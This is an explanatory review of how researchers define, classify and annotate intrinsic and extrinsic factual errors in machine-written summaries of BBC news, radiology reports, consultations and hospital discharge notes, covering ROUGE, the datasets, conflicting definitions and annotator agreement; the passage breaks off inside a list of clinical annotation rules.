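# Intrinsic and extrinsic factual errors in abstractive summaries of news and medical text

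## What is an abstractive summary checked against?

Abstractive summarisation condenses a text in new words rather than copying its most important sentences. Much of the research concerns news articles. A growing share concerns medicine, where the summary may be the conclusion of an X-ray report, the note of a consultation or the instructions a patient takes home from hospital. A reworded sentence may not match the original text, a risk that copying mostly avoids. Researchers divide these mismatches into intrinsic errors, which misrepresent or contradict the original, and extrinsic errors, which the original neither supports nor contradicts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied the two terms to summaries of BBC news, and *FAMESUMM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied them to medical text, though papers differ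 on the exact boundary between them.

An ankle X-ray report shows the difference between extractive and abstractive summaries. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the report, in which the radiologist finds the bone alignment, fractures, joint spaces, fluid and soft tissue all normal. An extractive summariser, which copies sentences from the text, returned "there is no joint effusion", meaning no excess fluid in the joint. This is accurate but nearly useless. The radiologist's own summary was "normal left ankle radiographs", which is abstractive because it combines the separate observations into an overall verdict that no sentence in the findings gives. An early neural network, given the same findings, produced "normal right ankle", which is short and fluent but names the wrong leg.

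### Support and truth

The source is the text that a summary condenses, such as a radiologist's findings, a news article, the transcript of a consultation or a hospital record. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true in the world. If someone had mislabelled the films, so that the report said "left" for a right ankle, the summary "normal left ankle" would be faithful but not factual. A summary can also be factual without being faithful. For example, a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London does not give the year of the election, so a summary that correctly places it in 2016 is unfaithful.

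Researchers disagree on whether a summary should be penalized for adding true information that is not in its source. Maynez and colleagues noted this lack of consensus and accepted additions that are true and improve the summary. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, were stricter with hospital summaries. They treated one section of the record as the only source of truth about the patient, because they could not expect annotators to read the rest of the file. They still allowed general medical advice, such as a reminder to take medicines as prescribed.

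Logic and linguistics have a more exact counterpart to support, called entailment. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is. A contradicts B if they cannot both be true, and A is neutral towards B if it leaves open whether B is true. For example, a chest X-ray report that records a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) entails "a pneumothorax is present" and contradicts "there is no pneumothorax". It is neutral towards "the pneumothorax followed a fall", unless the history mentions how the patient was hurt.

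The source has to entail the summary, but the reverse is rarely true because a summary leaves things out. A summary can therefore pass the test despite omitting important information, as a summary of that chest report could if it never mentioned the pneumothorax. A summary that just copies the document's first sentence also passes, since any document entails its own first sentence, as Maynez and colleagues point out.

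The result also depends on how much text counts as the source. The findings in the ankle report don't mention a side. The word "left" occurs only in a separate background section, which lists the views the radiographer took. If the source is the findings alone, both "left" and "right" are unsupported, and the radiologist's own summary fails along with the machine's. If the source includes the background, it entails "left" and contradicts "right". The neural network that produced the wrong side was given only the findings.

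### Scoring against a reference summary

Checking each statement against a source takes people a long time. Researchers have therefore often scored summaries automatically, by comparing them with a reference summary: the human-written summary that a dataset pairs with each source. The usual score is ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures that Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced. Its basic form is a proportion:

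$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{sequences of } N \text{ words in the reference that also occur in the candidate}}{\text{all sequences of } N \text{ words in the reference}}$$

Lin's own example shows the weakness. The reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one of its three pairs of adjacent words, "the gunman", so both have a ROUGE-2 of one third, although the second reverses who died. A variant called ROUGE-L does better by scoring the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It gives the first candidate 0.75, but the reversed one still gets 0.5.

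In medicine, ROUGE can score a false summary above a correct one. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) give a chest report that the radiologist summarized as "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue" (an effusion here is fluid around the lung). A candidate that began "no pneumothorax is observed" and got the rest right had a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct but wordier candidate had 0.44. The word "no" reverses the clinical finding, but ROUGE counts it as just one of the candidate's eight words.

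Maynez and colleagues found similar evidence in news. Three annotators judged machine-written and human-written summaries of 500 BBC articles. The researchers then measured how well automatic scores correlated with the judgments of faithfulness, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is perfect. The ROUGE variants reached 0.16 to 0.20. A classifier trained to recognise entailment reached 0.43, which is better but still far too weak to replace reading the summaries. Even so, MEDIQA 2021, a public competition in medical summarisation, officially ranked entries by ROUGE-2 (Ben Abacha, Mrabet and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the MEDIQA 2021 Shared Task on Summarization*). The organisers chose it for its record on general summarisation benchmarks, and added a comparison of clinical labels for the radiology task.

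Comparing labels removes the problem of counting words. In the 2019 radiology study, software read both the candidate and the reference and recorded whether each of a list of chest conditions was present. The score $s$ was the share of the $m$ conditions on which the two agreed:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[v_i = \hat{v}_i]$$

Here $v_i$ is the status of condition $i$ in the reference, $\hat{v}_i$ is its status in the candidate, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A candidate now loses a mark for wrongly stating "No pneumothorax." But leaving out a pneumothorax lowers the score as much as inventing one, so the score mixes omissions with false statements. Like ROUGE, it also compares the candidate only with the radiologist's summary and not with the findings, so a candidate that faithfully reports something the radiologist left out will lose marks.

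### Who wrote the references, and what they knew

How closely a reference summary follows its source depends on its writer, and most of the writers had information beyond the source. Five summarisation tasks recur in the research. The average lengths below come from *What is this Article about?* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2019) for news; *Better Late Than Never* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) for radiology and a subset of ACI-Bench; and *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) for full consultation notes. The hospital figures come from Hegselmann and colleagues. A token is a word or a fragment of one, so counts in words and in tokens are only roughly comparable.

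| Dataset | Source | Reference summary | Source length | Summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC article without its first sentence | That first sentence | 431 words | 23 words |
| CNN | News article | Bullet-point highlights | 761 words | 46 words |
| Daily Mail | News article | Bullet-point highlights | 653 words | 55 words |
| MEDIQA 2021 radiology | Findings | Impression | 52 tokens | 14 tokens |
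| ACI-Bench, all 207 visits | Consultation transcript | Full clinical note | 1,302 tokens | 490 tokens |
| ACI-Bench, 126 visits | Consultation transcript | Probably the assessment and plan only | 1,512 tokens | 211 tokens |
| PriMock57 | Consultation transcript | Full clinical note | 1,489 tokens | 161 tokens |
| MIMIC discharge | Brief hospital course | Discharge instructions | 552 words | 113 words |

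News summaries condense their sources far more than radiology summaries do. A BBC summary is about 5 per cent of the length of its article, while a radiology summary is about 27 per cent of the length of the findings it summarises.

Most of these datasets are several years old, but researchers still build on them. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) describes a Hindi dataset made from XSum, and *Ran Score* (2026) draws its English reports from MIMIC-CXR, the source of most of the MEDIQA radiology data. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025) reuses ACI-Bench and PriMock57 to extract medical orders from conversations.

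XSum consists of 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each opens with a sentence that sums up the story, usually written by the same journalist as the rest. XSum removes that sentence from the article and uses it as the reference, and *XL-Sum* (2021) later extended a similar design to 44 languages. The journalist could draw on notes, agency copy and general knowledge, and wrote the remaining paragraphs for people who had already read the first sentence. In one article, about a light aircraft that killed two people on a Portuguese beach, the source begins with the location of "the incident" because the sentence explaining what happened was removed to serve as the reference.

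*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) introduced the CNN and Daily Mail data as a test of reading comprehension. The data contained about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, with the bullet points that the two outlets print alongside their stories. A system had to use the article to fill in a name removed from each bullet point. Summarisation researchers later used the bullet points as reference summaries. Staff at the outlets presumably had the whole article in front of them when they wrote the bullet points.

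Narayan and colleagues found that the bullet points, which Hermann and colleagues had called abstractive, are much closer to copying than the BBC sentences are. About 17 per cent of the words in a CNN or Daily Mail reference are absent from the article, compared with 36 per cent in XSum. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are about 54 and 83 per cent. Using the opening sentences of a Daily Mail article as its summary gives a ROUGE-1 of 41 out of 100, compared with 16 on XSum. A system can therefore score well on the highlights while rewording very little, and results on one of the two news datasets are a poor guide to results on the other.

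In radiology, the same person writes the source and the summary. The radiologist dictates the findings, then condenses them into a short closing section, the impression, with the patient's condition in mind. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper cites surveys in which more than half of referring doctors read only the impression. The radiologist writing it has seen the images, the reason for the examination and often earlier scans. Summarisation systems usually get much less. *Improving Radiology Summarization with Radiograph and Anatomy Prompts* (2022) reports that recent systems mainly used the findings text and ignored the images, though the MEDIQA organisers also supplied the background section.

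The 91,544 training reports all come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Half of the 600 test reports come from an Indiana University collection and half from Stanford. The organisers wanted to see whether systems could handle reports from other hospitals, so a low score on this set may partly reflect differences in how hospitals write reports.

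Real consultations are private, so the public datasets use invented ones. To create *PriMock57*, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) hired seven clinicians and 57 actors, gave each actor a card with symptoms and a medical history, and recorded online consultations of about nine minutes. The clinician then wrote the note, as in ordinary practice. One note includes "Looks well, not in pain" under examination. The clinician could judge how the patient looked, which a transcript of their speech does not record.

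Medical experts wrote some of the conversations behind the ACI-Bench notes, and a doctor and a lay volunteer acted out the others. Software drafted the notes and experts rewrote them, originally for marketing demonstrations. To make the notes realistic, their makers added details from imaginary patient records, such as blood pressure readings that nobody mentions in the conversation. Yim and colleagues had four annotators with medical backgrounds mark the passages that the conversation didn't support, then deleted those passages automatically. They kept some unsupported details whose removal would have damaged the note, including patients' names and ages and the "type II" in a mention of diabetes. The cleaned notes stay closer to the conversation than real clinical notes, which routinely draw on the patient's record.

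The hospital task uses MIMIC-IV-Note, a set of 331,793 de-identified notes from the same Boston hospital. Each note has a brief hospital course, which describes the stay for other clinicians, and discharge instructions, which explain it to the patient. Hegselmann and colleagues used the first section as the source and the second as the summary, and kept 100,175 usable examples. A summariser therefore has to translate medical language as well as shorten it. The doctors who wrote the instructions knew the patient, so they could include facts from other parts of the record, facts that nobody had written down, and changes made just before the patient left. Hegselmann and colleagues label such statements hallucinations, but warn that in a doctor's own summary they are usually not mistakes. They also released a version of the dataset in which the source is every section before the instructions.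 A drug that appears only in the admission history would be supported in that version but not in the shorter one.

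## What separates an intrinsic error from an extrinsic one?

Once annotators have settled what counts as the source, they can look for statements that it does not support. Researchers classify these statements in one of two ways. An origin-based definition classifies them by whether the wrong words come from the source or from outside it. A contradiction-based definition classifies them by whether the source contradicts them. Papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for both, although the two definitions can give the same sentence opposite labels.

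### Where the words come from

Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by origin. They looked for spans (runs of consecutive words) in the summary that the document does not support. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document. They called a span intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the document, and extrinsic if it added material that the document does not contain.

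Maynez and colleagues' main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination. One system called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", and another called the Labour politician Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article does not confirm either description, but both reuse its terms, so the researchers labelled them intrinsic. A third system changed Goldsmith's first name to "Nigel", which they labelled extrinsic because the name does not occur in the article. They also labelled "2016" in the journalist's own summary extrinsic, although it is correct.

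Sorting errors by origin is appealing because it suggests a cause. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors arise when a system represents the document poorly. They linked extrinsic errors to the decoder, the part of the system that writes the summary, which may generate text like a free-running language model when it has too little information about the document. A summary's wording cannot confirm this hypothesis, because a system could produce "London mayor" from patterns in its training data and an annotator would still find the words in the article.

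In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), Goyal and Durrett classed "Paul Telstra" as an intrinsic error because it combines two separate names from the article, and an invented press conference as an extrinsic one. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) adopted their definitions, describing intrinsic errors as misinterpretations of the article and extrinsic errors as new information. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) used an almost mechanical test, classing an error as intrinsic if its words occur in the dialogue and extrinsic if they do not.

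Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) found in *BUMP* that even searching an article for a summary's words requires rules. They asked people to insert one error at a time into CNN and Daily Mail summaries. One article reports that customs officials seized nearly 250 kilograms of cocaine, and it values a haul of drugs at more than $105 million. An annotator changed the value to $250 million. The researchers labelled this error intrinsic, and the number 250 does appear in the article, but as a weight. They also counted words that an article only implies. When a story said that the footballer Ashley Young "moved to" Manchester United, they treated the verb "joined" as present.

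The length of the source also affects how errors are classified. A long document contains more different words than a short one, so a wrong word is more likely to occur somewhere in it by chance. An origin-based count of intrinsic errors will therefore tend to be higher for a whole hospital record than for four lines of X-ray findings, even if the summariser makes the same mistakes.

### Whether the source contradicts the statement

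The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) defines an intrinsic error as a fact that the source contradicts, and an extrinsic error as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Huang and colleagues presented these as the categories that Maynez and colleagues had already named, without mentioning that the definitions had changed. A later, widely used survey, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), uses the same definitions.

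The definition translates directly into logic. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, analysed it using entailment, written $\models$. For a source $S$ and a statement $h$ in the summary, there are three possibilities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S \models h &\quad \text{the statement is faithful} \\
S \models \neg h &\quad \text{the error is intrinsic} \\
S \not\models h \ \text{ and } \ S \not\models \neg h &\quad \text{the error is extrinsic}
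\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\neg h$ means "not $h$". The scheme assumes the source is consistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a hospital record that describes a fracture as left-sided on one page and right-sided on another would both support and contradict every statement in the summary.

Classifying an error as intrinsic or extrinsic takes judgment. Huang and colleagues give the example of an article about an earthquake that struck north of the Italian city of Lucca, with no immediate reports of injuries. A summary puts the earthquake in central Italy and adds that it killed at least seven people. They class "central" as intrinsic because the article has "north", and the deaths as extrinsic because the article does not report them. Someone could reasonably dispute both labels. A place north of Lucca might still be in central Italy, and "no immediate reports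 of injuries" comes close to ruling out seven deaths.

The distinction is difficult partly because readers take more from a text than its literal content. In van Deemter's example, people who hear a weather forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane infer that there won't be one. Doctors make the same kind of inference from radiology reports. Suppose the findings record a small right pleural effusion and the summary moves it to the left. Patients can have fluid around both lungs, so the findings don't logically rule out a left effusion. But a doctor expects the radiologist to mention any visible fluid, and will infer from the lack of any mention that the left side is clear. On that reading, the findings contradict the summary. Van Deemter argues that annotators should take such inferences into account.

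Hegselmann and colleagues' annotation guidelines for hospital summaries separate contradicted facts from unsupported ones. They use a single label for contradictions. Because most errors were unsupported facts, the guidelines divide these into nine labels by content, such as medication, procedure or time. The annotators did not have to decide where a wrong word came from.

### Where the two definitions disagree

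Maynez and colleagues classify "former London mayoral candidate" as an intrinsic error because the description reuses the article's terms. But they say only that the article does not confirm it. Goldsmith could have stood in an earlier election without making anything in the article false, so the error is extrinsic under a contradiction-based definition. "Nigel Goldsmith" is extrinsic by the first definition because the name "Nigel" comes from outside the article, but intrinsic by the second because the article gives the candidate's first name as Zac.

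Papers differ in the same way over a common example, a short article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Ma and colleagues class the sentence "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019" as extrinsic because the article contains no verb for rejecting. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, classes a summary claiming that the FDA rejected the vaccine as intrinsic. Ji and colleagues also class "approved in 2021" as intrinsic, although the article does not contain the year 2021.

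Some papers mix the two definitions. Huang and colleagues define intrinsic errors by contradiction, but later in the same survey they give an example that fits only the origin-based definition. They label the summary "Jenny likes playing football" an intrinsic error when the source is "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football." The summary doesn't contradict the source, since Jenny may like both. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), another survey, requires an intrinsic error both to contradict the source and to result from recombining its content. It defines an extrinsic error as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A contradiction made with outside words, such as the FDA "rejecting" the vaccine, then fits neither category.

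The table uses an invented radiology example to show all four combinations. Each cell gives a faulty summary and its label under each definition. The findings are "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged. New left basal opacity." A basal opacity is a pale patch at the bottom of the lung on the X-ray.

| | The source contradicts the statement | The source leaves the statement open |
|---|---|---|
| **The wrong word is in the source** | "New right pleural effusion." Origin: intrinsic. Contradiction: intrinsic. | "Small left basal opacity." Origin: intrinsic. Contradiction: extrinsic. |
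| **The wrong word is not in the source** | "Right pleural effusion has resolved." Origin: extrinsic. Contradiction: intrinsic. | "Right pleural effusion due to heart failure." Origin: extrinsic. Contradiction: extrinsic. |

In the top row, the summariser has attached a word to the wrong finding. In the source, "new" describes the opacity, and the effusion is unchanged, so it cannot be new. "Small" describes the effusion, and the findings do not give the size of the opacity. In the bottom row, "resolved" and "heart failure" both come from outside the source, but only "resolved" conflicts with the findings.

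The choice of definition therefore affects how many errors are counted as intrinsic or extrinsic. Under a definition based on contradiction rather than origin, errors like "small left basal opacity" no longer count as intrinsic, while errors like "resolved" now do. The intrinsic total could rise, fall or stay the same, so converting one count into the other requires going back to the summaries.

Below, where a study's definition is unclear, "intrinsic" means that the source contradicts the statement as an ordinary reader of that kind of text would understand it, and "extrinsic" means that the source neither supports nor contradicts it. This suits medical text better than sorting errors by origin, because a doctor who reads that an effusion has resolved is misled about the findings whether or not the word "resolved" appears in them. It also matches the three classes of entailment, contradiction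 and neutrality. Studies that state a definition keep their own labels, which in much of the news research are based on origin.

### Errors that are true

Neither definition depends on whether the statement is true in the world. The patient in the invented example may have heart failure, in which case the summary would be factual but unfaithful. An intrinsic error can also be true. If the radiologist dictated "unchanged" by mistake and the fluid had cleared, "resolved" would contradict the source but be correct. Maynez and colleagues allow for this and use "factual hallucination" for true content of either kind that is not in the document.

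Researchers differ in how they classify true information that a summary adds to its source. Maynez and colleagues call it extrinsic hallucination and treat its truth as a separate question. *CLIFF* (2021) labels it "world knowledge" and does not count it as an error. In its example, a summary mentions "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The name "Wayne" is not in the source but is correct, so *CLIFF* labels it world knowledge, but "Manchester City" an extrinsic error. Maynez and colleagues would have counted both as extrinsic.

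*Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) classifies all added information as extrinsic, then subdivides it using an internet search. If the search confirms the information, the error is extrinsic and factual. Information that was once accurate but is now out of date gets its own label. Anything the search cannot confirm is "nonfactual", whether it is false or true but unpublished.

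An internet search would not verify most statements about a patient. It can confirm that heart failure often causes pleural effusions, but not that heart failure caused a particular patient's. Checking that would require the rest of the record, the images or the patient. Hegselmann and colleagues' guidelines treat general medical knowledge separately, with a label for incorrect medical facts alongside those for unsupported and contradicted ones.

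### Noun phrases and predicates

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, divided both intrinsic and extrinsic errors into noun phrase errors and predicate errors. These four classes show which part of the sentence is wrong, which the intrinsic and extrinsic labels alone do not. The researchers wanted to compare annotated news datasets that each had their own error types, and they found that most of those types fitted into the four classes.

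Tang and colleagues sort errors by origin. They define an intrinsic error as one that misrepresents words from the source, and an extrinsic error as one that introduces words that are not from the source and cannot be verified against it. They also distinguish noun phrase errors, which affect a subject, an object or the object of a preposition, from predicate errors, which affect the main verb or an adverb closely tied to it. One of their examples of an extrinsic noun phrase error is a summary in which drilling for shale gas stops after "a magnitude-7.5 earthquake". They added a separate class for cases where annotators had marked an entire sentence as wrong.

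Ma and colleagues use nearly the same division, with "entity" in place of "noun phrase", and illustrate all four classes with the Ebola article. According to the article, the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA to produce the vaccine, and a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year.

| | Intrinsic by origin | Extrinsic by origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Entity** | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." | "The SARS vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
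| **Predicate** | "The Ebola vaccine was produced by the FDA in 2019." | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |

They also divide circumstance errors, meaning errors in the time, duration or place of an event, into intrinsic and extrinsic. Wrong quantities count as entity errors, a rule that their annotators often got wrong. They dropped the distinction for pronouns that refer to the wrong person or to nobody, because it is generally unclear whether a wrong pronoun that does not occur in the article is intrinsic or extrinsic.

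These grammatical classes are harder to apply to radiology reports, because radiologists often leave out verbs. In "small right pleural effusion, unchanged", the word "unchanged" acts as the predicate, so replacing it with "resolved" is a predicate error. Adding "due to heart failure" is a noun phrase error. A mistake in the side of the body is harder to classify. Under the scheme of Ma and colleagues, it would be an entity error if "right" is an attribute of the effusion, or a circumstance error if "right" is a location. Researchers working on radiology reports have developed their own error types.

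### A newer meaning of "extrinsic"

Since 2025, some researchers have used "extrinsic" in a sense that has little to do with summaries. Chatbots often answer questions without a source text to check the answer against. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for large language models, therefore redefines both terms. It calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if the input contradicts it or does not support it. Three of the HalluLens researchers, including Ji, had also worked on the 2022 survey that defined the terms by whether the output contradicts the source.

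Bang and colleagues wanted to separate hallucination from falsehood. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names the Tokyo games of 2021. The answer is wrong, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Describing a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist is an extrinsic hallucination. Now suppose a document places the 2024 games in Cape Town, and the model is asked where the games were held according to the document. If it answers "Paris", the answer is true in the world but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

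*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) tests for extrinsic hallucination with questions based on Wikipedia, which it assumes is in the training data of most advanced models, and questions about made-up things. It tests for intrinsic hallucination with questions about passages, but half of the questions have no answer in the passage. A model that invents an answer to one of those adds something that the passage leaves open, which research on summaries would usually call extrinsic. Cossio's taxonomy defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with training data "or reality", which brings back the question of truth that Bang and colleagues had tried to keep out.

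The newer usage can erase the older distinction when it is applied to summaries. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tests whether measures of a model's uncertainty can reveal its hallucinations. One of its datasets, RAGTruth, includes summaries in which people marked every passage that conflicts with the source or lacks support in it. Following Bang and colleagues, the paper counts all of these passages as intrinsic errors. An invented cause for a pleural effusion would therefore be intrinsic in this study but extrinsic under both of the older definitions. Two papers could identify the same errors in the same summaries, and one could report that all of them are intrinsic while the other reports that most are extrinsic.

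Agnimo and colleagues warn that differences in results across such benchmarks partly reflect different definitions rather than different methods. The mismatch is especially large for medical summaries. A model's training data may contain a lot about heart failure, but it will not normally contain the record of the patient whose X-ray the model is summarising. A low rate of extrinsic hallucination on HalluLens is evidence that a model recalls Wikipedia accurately and declines to describe things that do not exist, but not evidence about how often it would add a diagnosis that the radiologist never mentioned.

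## How do people annotate the two kinds, and how well do they agree?

To apply either definition, annotators must compare each summary with its source and decide which statements lack support. The rules they follow affect how many errors they count, and careful annotators following the same rules still mark different words.

### Marking errors in BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues drew their 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. Each article had five one-sentence summaries, one by the journalist and four by neural networks. Three annotators fluent in English each judged all 2,500 summaries, after practising in two pilot rounds on other articles.

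The annotators highlighted every unsupported span and then labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. The researchers told them to ignore the summary's quality.

A summary counted as containing an intrinsic error only if each of the three annotators marked at least one word in it as intrinsic, and likewise for extrinsic errors. By this standard, about 1,530 of the 2,000 machine summaries (77 per cent) contained an error of some kind. But 1,869 (93 per cent) had at least one marked span, presumably because one or two annotators often marked an error that the others did not.

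In a second round, three annotators judged each of those 1,869 summaries true or false, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. The researchers left out the journalists' summaries, which they presumed to be factual. The annotators counted a summary as false if it contradicted its article. If it added something that the article neither supported nor contradicted, they looked for outside evidence and counted the summary as true only if they could confirm all of it.

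In this round, annotators gave one verdict on each summary as a whole. The researchers give the example of a machine summary that correctly dates the London mayoral election to 2016 but attributes a bid for the nomination to "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. The invented name makes the whole summary false. The share of summaries judged true therefore understates the share of individual additions that are true.

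### Words, spans, sentences and whole summaries

The unit researchers count can change which system looks better. The table compares extrinsic errors from two of the four networks. The pointer-generator is an older design that can copy words from the article, while BERTS2S learned from a large body of general text before training on summaries. The span and word counts sum the marks of all three annotators.

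| Extrinsic errors, by unit | Pointer-generator | BERTS2S |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with at least one | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| Marked spans | 1,424 | 1,520 |
| Marked words | 12,075 | 9,302 |

The pointer-generator and BERTS2S have marked spans in nearly the same share of summaries, and the pointer-generator has slightly fewer spans overall. But its spans averaged 8.5 words, compared with 6.1 for BERTS2S, so it produced about 30 per cent more unsupported words.

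Marking words or spans shows exactly what is wrong, but it requires annotators to agree on where an error starts and ends. Judging a whole sentence avoids that problem but mixes the two kinds of error when a sentence contains both. About 8 per cent of the pointer-generator's one-sentence summaries had both an intrinsic and an extrinsic error.

The share of summaries that contain an error also depends on their length. Suppose that 5 per cent of sentences in both news and hospital summaries contain an error, and that errors occur independently. A one-sentence news summary then has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error, while a 14-sentence hospital summary has a 51 per cent chance.

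### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when errors are rare, because two people who mark almost nothing will agree on nearly every item. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance if each annotator marked the same number of errors but placed them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles three or more annotators.

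Errors were rare in the machine-written summaries of hospital stays used to test *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for flagging sentences in medical summaries that a clinician should check. Two clinicians independently read 228 sentences from these summaries and marked those that the record did not support.

| | Clinician 2: unsupported | Clinician 2: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
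| **Clinician 1: unsupported** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Clinician 1: supported** | 2 | 214 | 216 |
| **Total** | 6 | 222 | 228 |

The clinicians gave the same label to 218 of the 228 sentences, or 95.6 per cent. Chance would already produce 92.4 per cent:

$$p_e = \frac{12}{228}\cdot\frac{6}{228} + \frac{216}{228}\cdot\frac{222}{228} = 0.924$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.956 - 0.924}{1 - 0.924} = 0.42$$

The clinicians mostly agreed on sentences that neither had any reason to question. Both marked only four of the 14 sentences that at least one of them marked as unsupported. If each had marked half of all the sentences and they had still disagreed about ten, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.91. Kappas from two datasets are therefore hard to compare when errors are common in one and rare in the other.

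Another common score, F1, also depends on what is counted. It is twice the number of items that both annotators marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. For the same hospital sentences, Bedi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.98 for agreement on supported sentences and 0.44 for agreement on unsupported ones, which is the relevant figure for a study of errors.

For the BBC summaries, Maynez and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa word by word, with each word labelled faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. Kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, depending on which system or person wrote the summaries. For the true-or-false judgments, it was 0.88 to 0.91. Those judgments were simpler in one respect, since annotators gave a single verdict and could agree without choosing the same words or the same kind of error.

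### Conflicting labels in news datasets

Tang and colleagues merged nine annotated datasets of news summaries and list kappas for six of them. The lowest was 0.34, for crowd workers judging sentences from summaries of BBC articles. The highest was 0.81, for researchers and graduate students judging names and other entities. Tang and colleagues list 0.80 for the BBC dataset described earlier, which is higher than the word-level figures in the appendix of that dataset's paper.

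Expertise does not explain all the variation in agreement. In CLIFF, two experts labelled individual words, and their agreement was only 0.35 on BBC summaries and 0.45 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Their task may have been harder because they had to distinguish errors from true world knowledge as well as intrinsic errors from extrinsic ones.

Some summaries appeared in more than one dataset, so their labels could be compared directly. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that were labelled consistent with the article in one dataset and inconsistent in another. Of these conflicts, 98 were between the dataset of Maynez and colleagues and FRANK, in which crowd workers labelled errors sentence by sentence. They affect about a tenth of FRANK's 1,000 summaries of BBC articles. The conflicts are about whether a summary contains any error at all, rather than which kind it contains. Tang and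 colleagues resolved them using their own judgment.

The two datasets also had very different mixes of error types for the same summaries. Part of the difference came from converting FRANK's labels, because its "out of article" label, for statements that do not appear in the source, could correspond to either an extrinsic noun phrase error or an extrinsic predicate error.

CLIFF and the dataset by Goyal and Durrett differ on which errors are most prominent in summaries by BART, a pretrained summariser. On BBC articles, intrinsic errors were more prominent in Goyal and Durrett's annotations, while extrinsic noun phrase errors were more prominent in CLIFF's. Conversion is a less likely explanation here because both datasets label errors directly as intrinsic or extrinsic. The two teams may have sampled different articles, so the contrast does not prove that they would have labelled the same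 sentence differently. But when Tang and colleagues rechecked 30 faulty summaries from each of three datasets, they repeatedly found errors labelled intrinsic that they considered extrinsic, or the reverse. Differences in the proportion of intrinsic errors between news datasets may therefore reflect the annotators as much as the summarisers.

### Rules for annotating clinical summaries

Clinical annotators need to know enough medicine to judge whether "fluid in your lungs" fairly describes a technical diagnosis. Hegselmann and colleagues used two sixth-year German medical students who had passed their second state examination and were working in a hospital. After practising on twelve examples, the students worked separately to label 100 doctor-written and 100 machine-written summaries, then discussed their differences until they agreed on final labels.

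The work took each student about 70 hours. Labelling a doctor-written summary took about 18 minutes and a machine-written one about 12. The machine-written summaries went faster partly because all 100 were based on 20 patients' records, so the students had less source text to learn.

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, reprint the guidelines as instructions for a language model that looks for errors. They use its output to train summarisers on pairs of better and worse summaries. The guidelines settle several questions that a definition of intrinsic and extrinsic errors leaves open:

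- **How much to mark.** Annotators mark the smallest span that someone would have to replace to make the statement correct and grammatical. Suppose a summary says "we transitioned you to oral oxycodone". If the record mentions no change of medication, they mark everything from "transitioned" onwards. If it mentions a switch to another drug, they mark "oral oxycodone", and if that drug was also an oral one, just "oxycodone".
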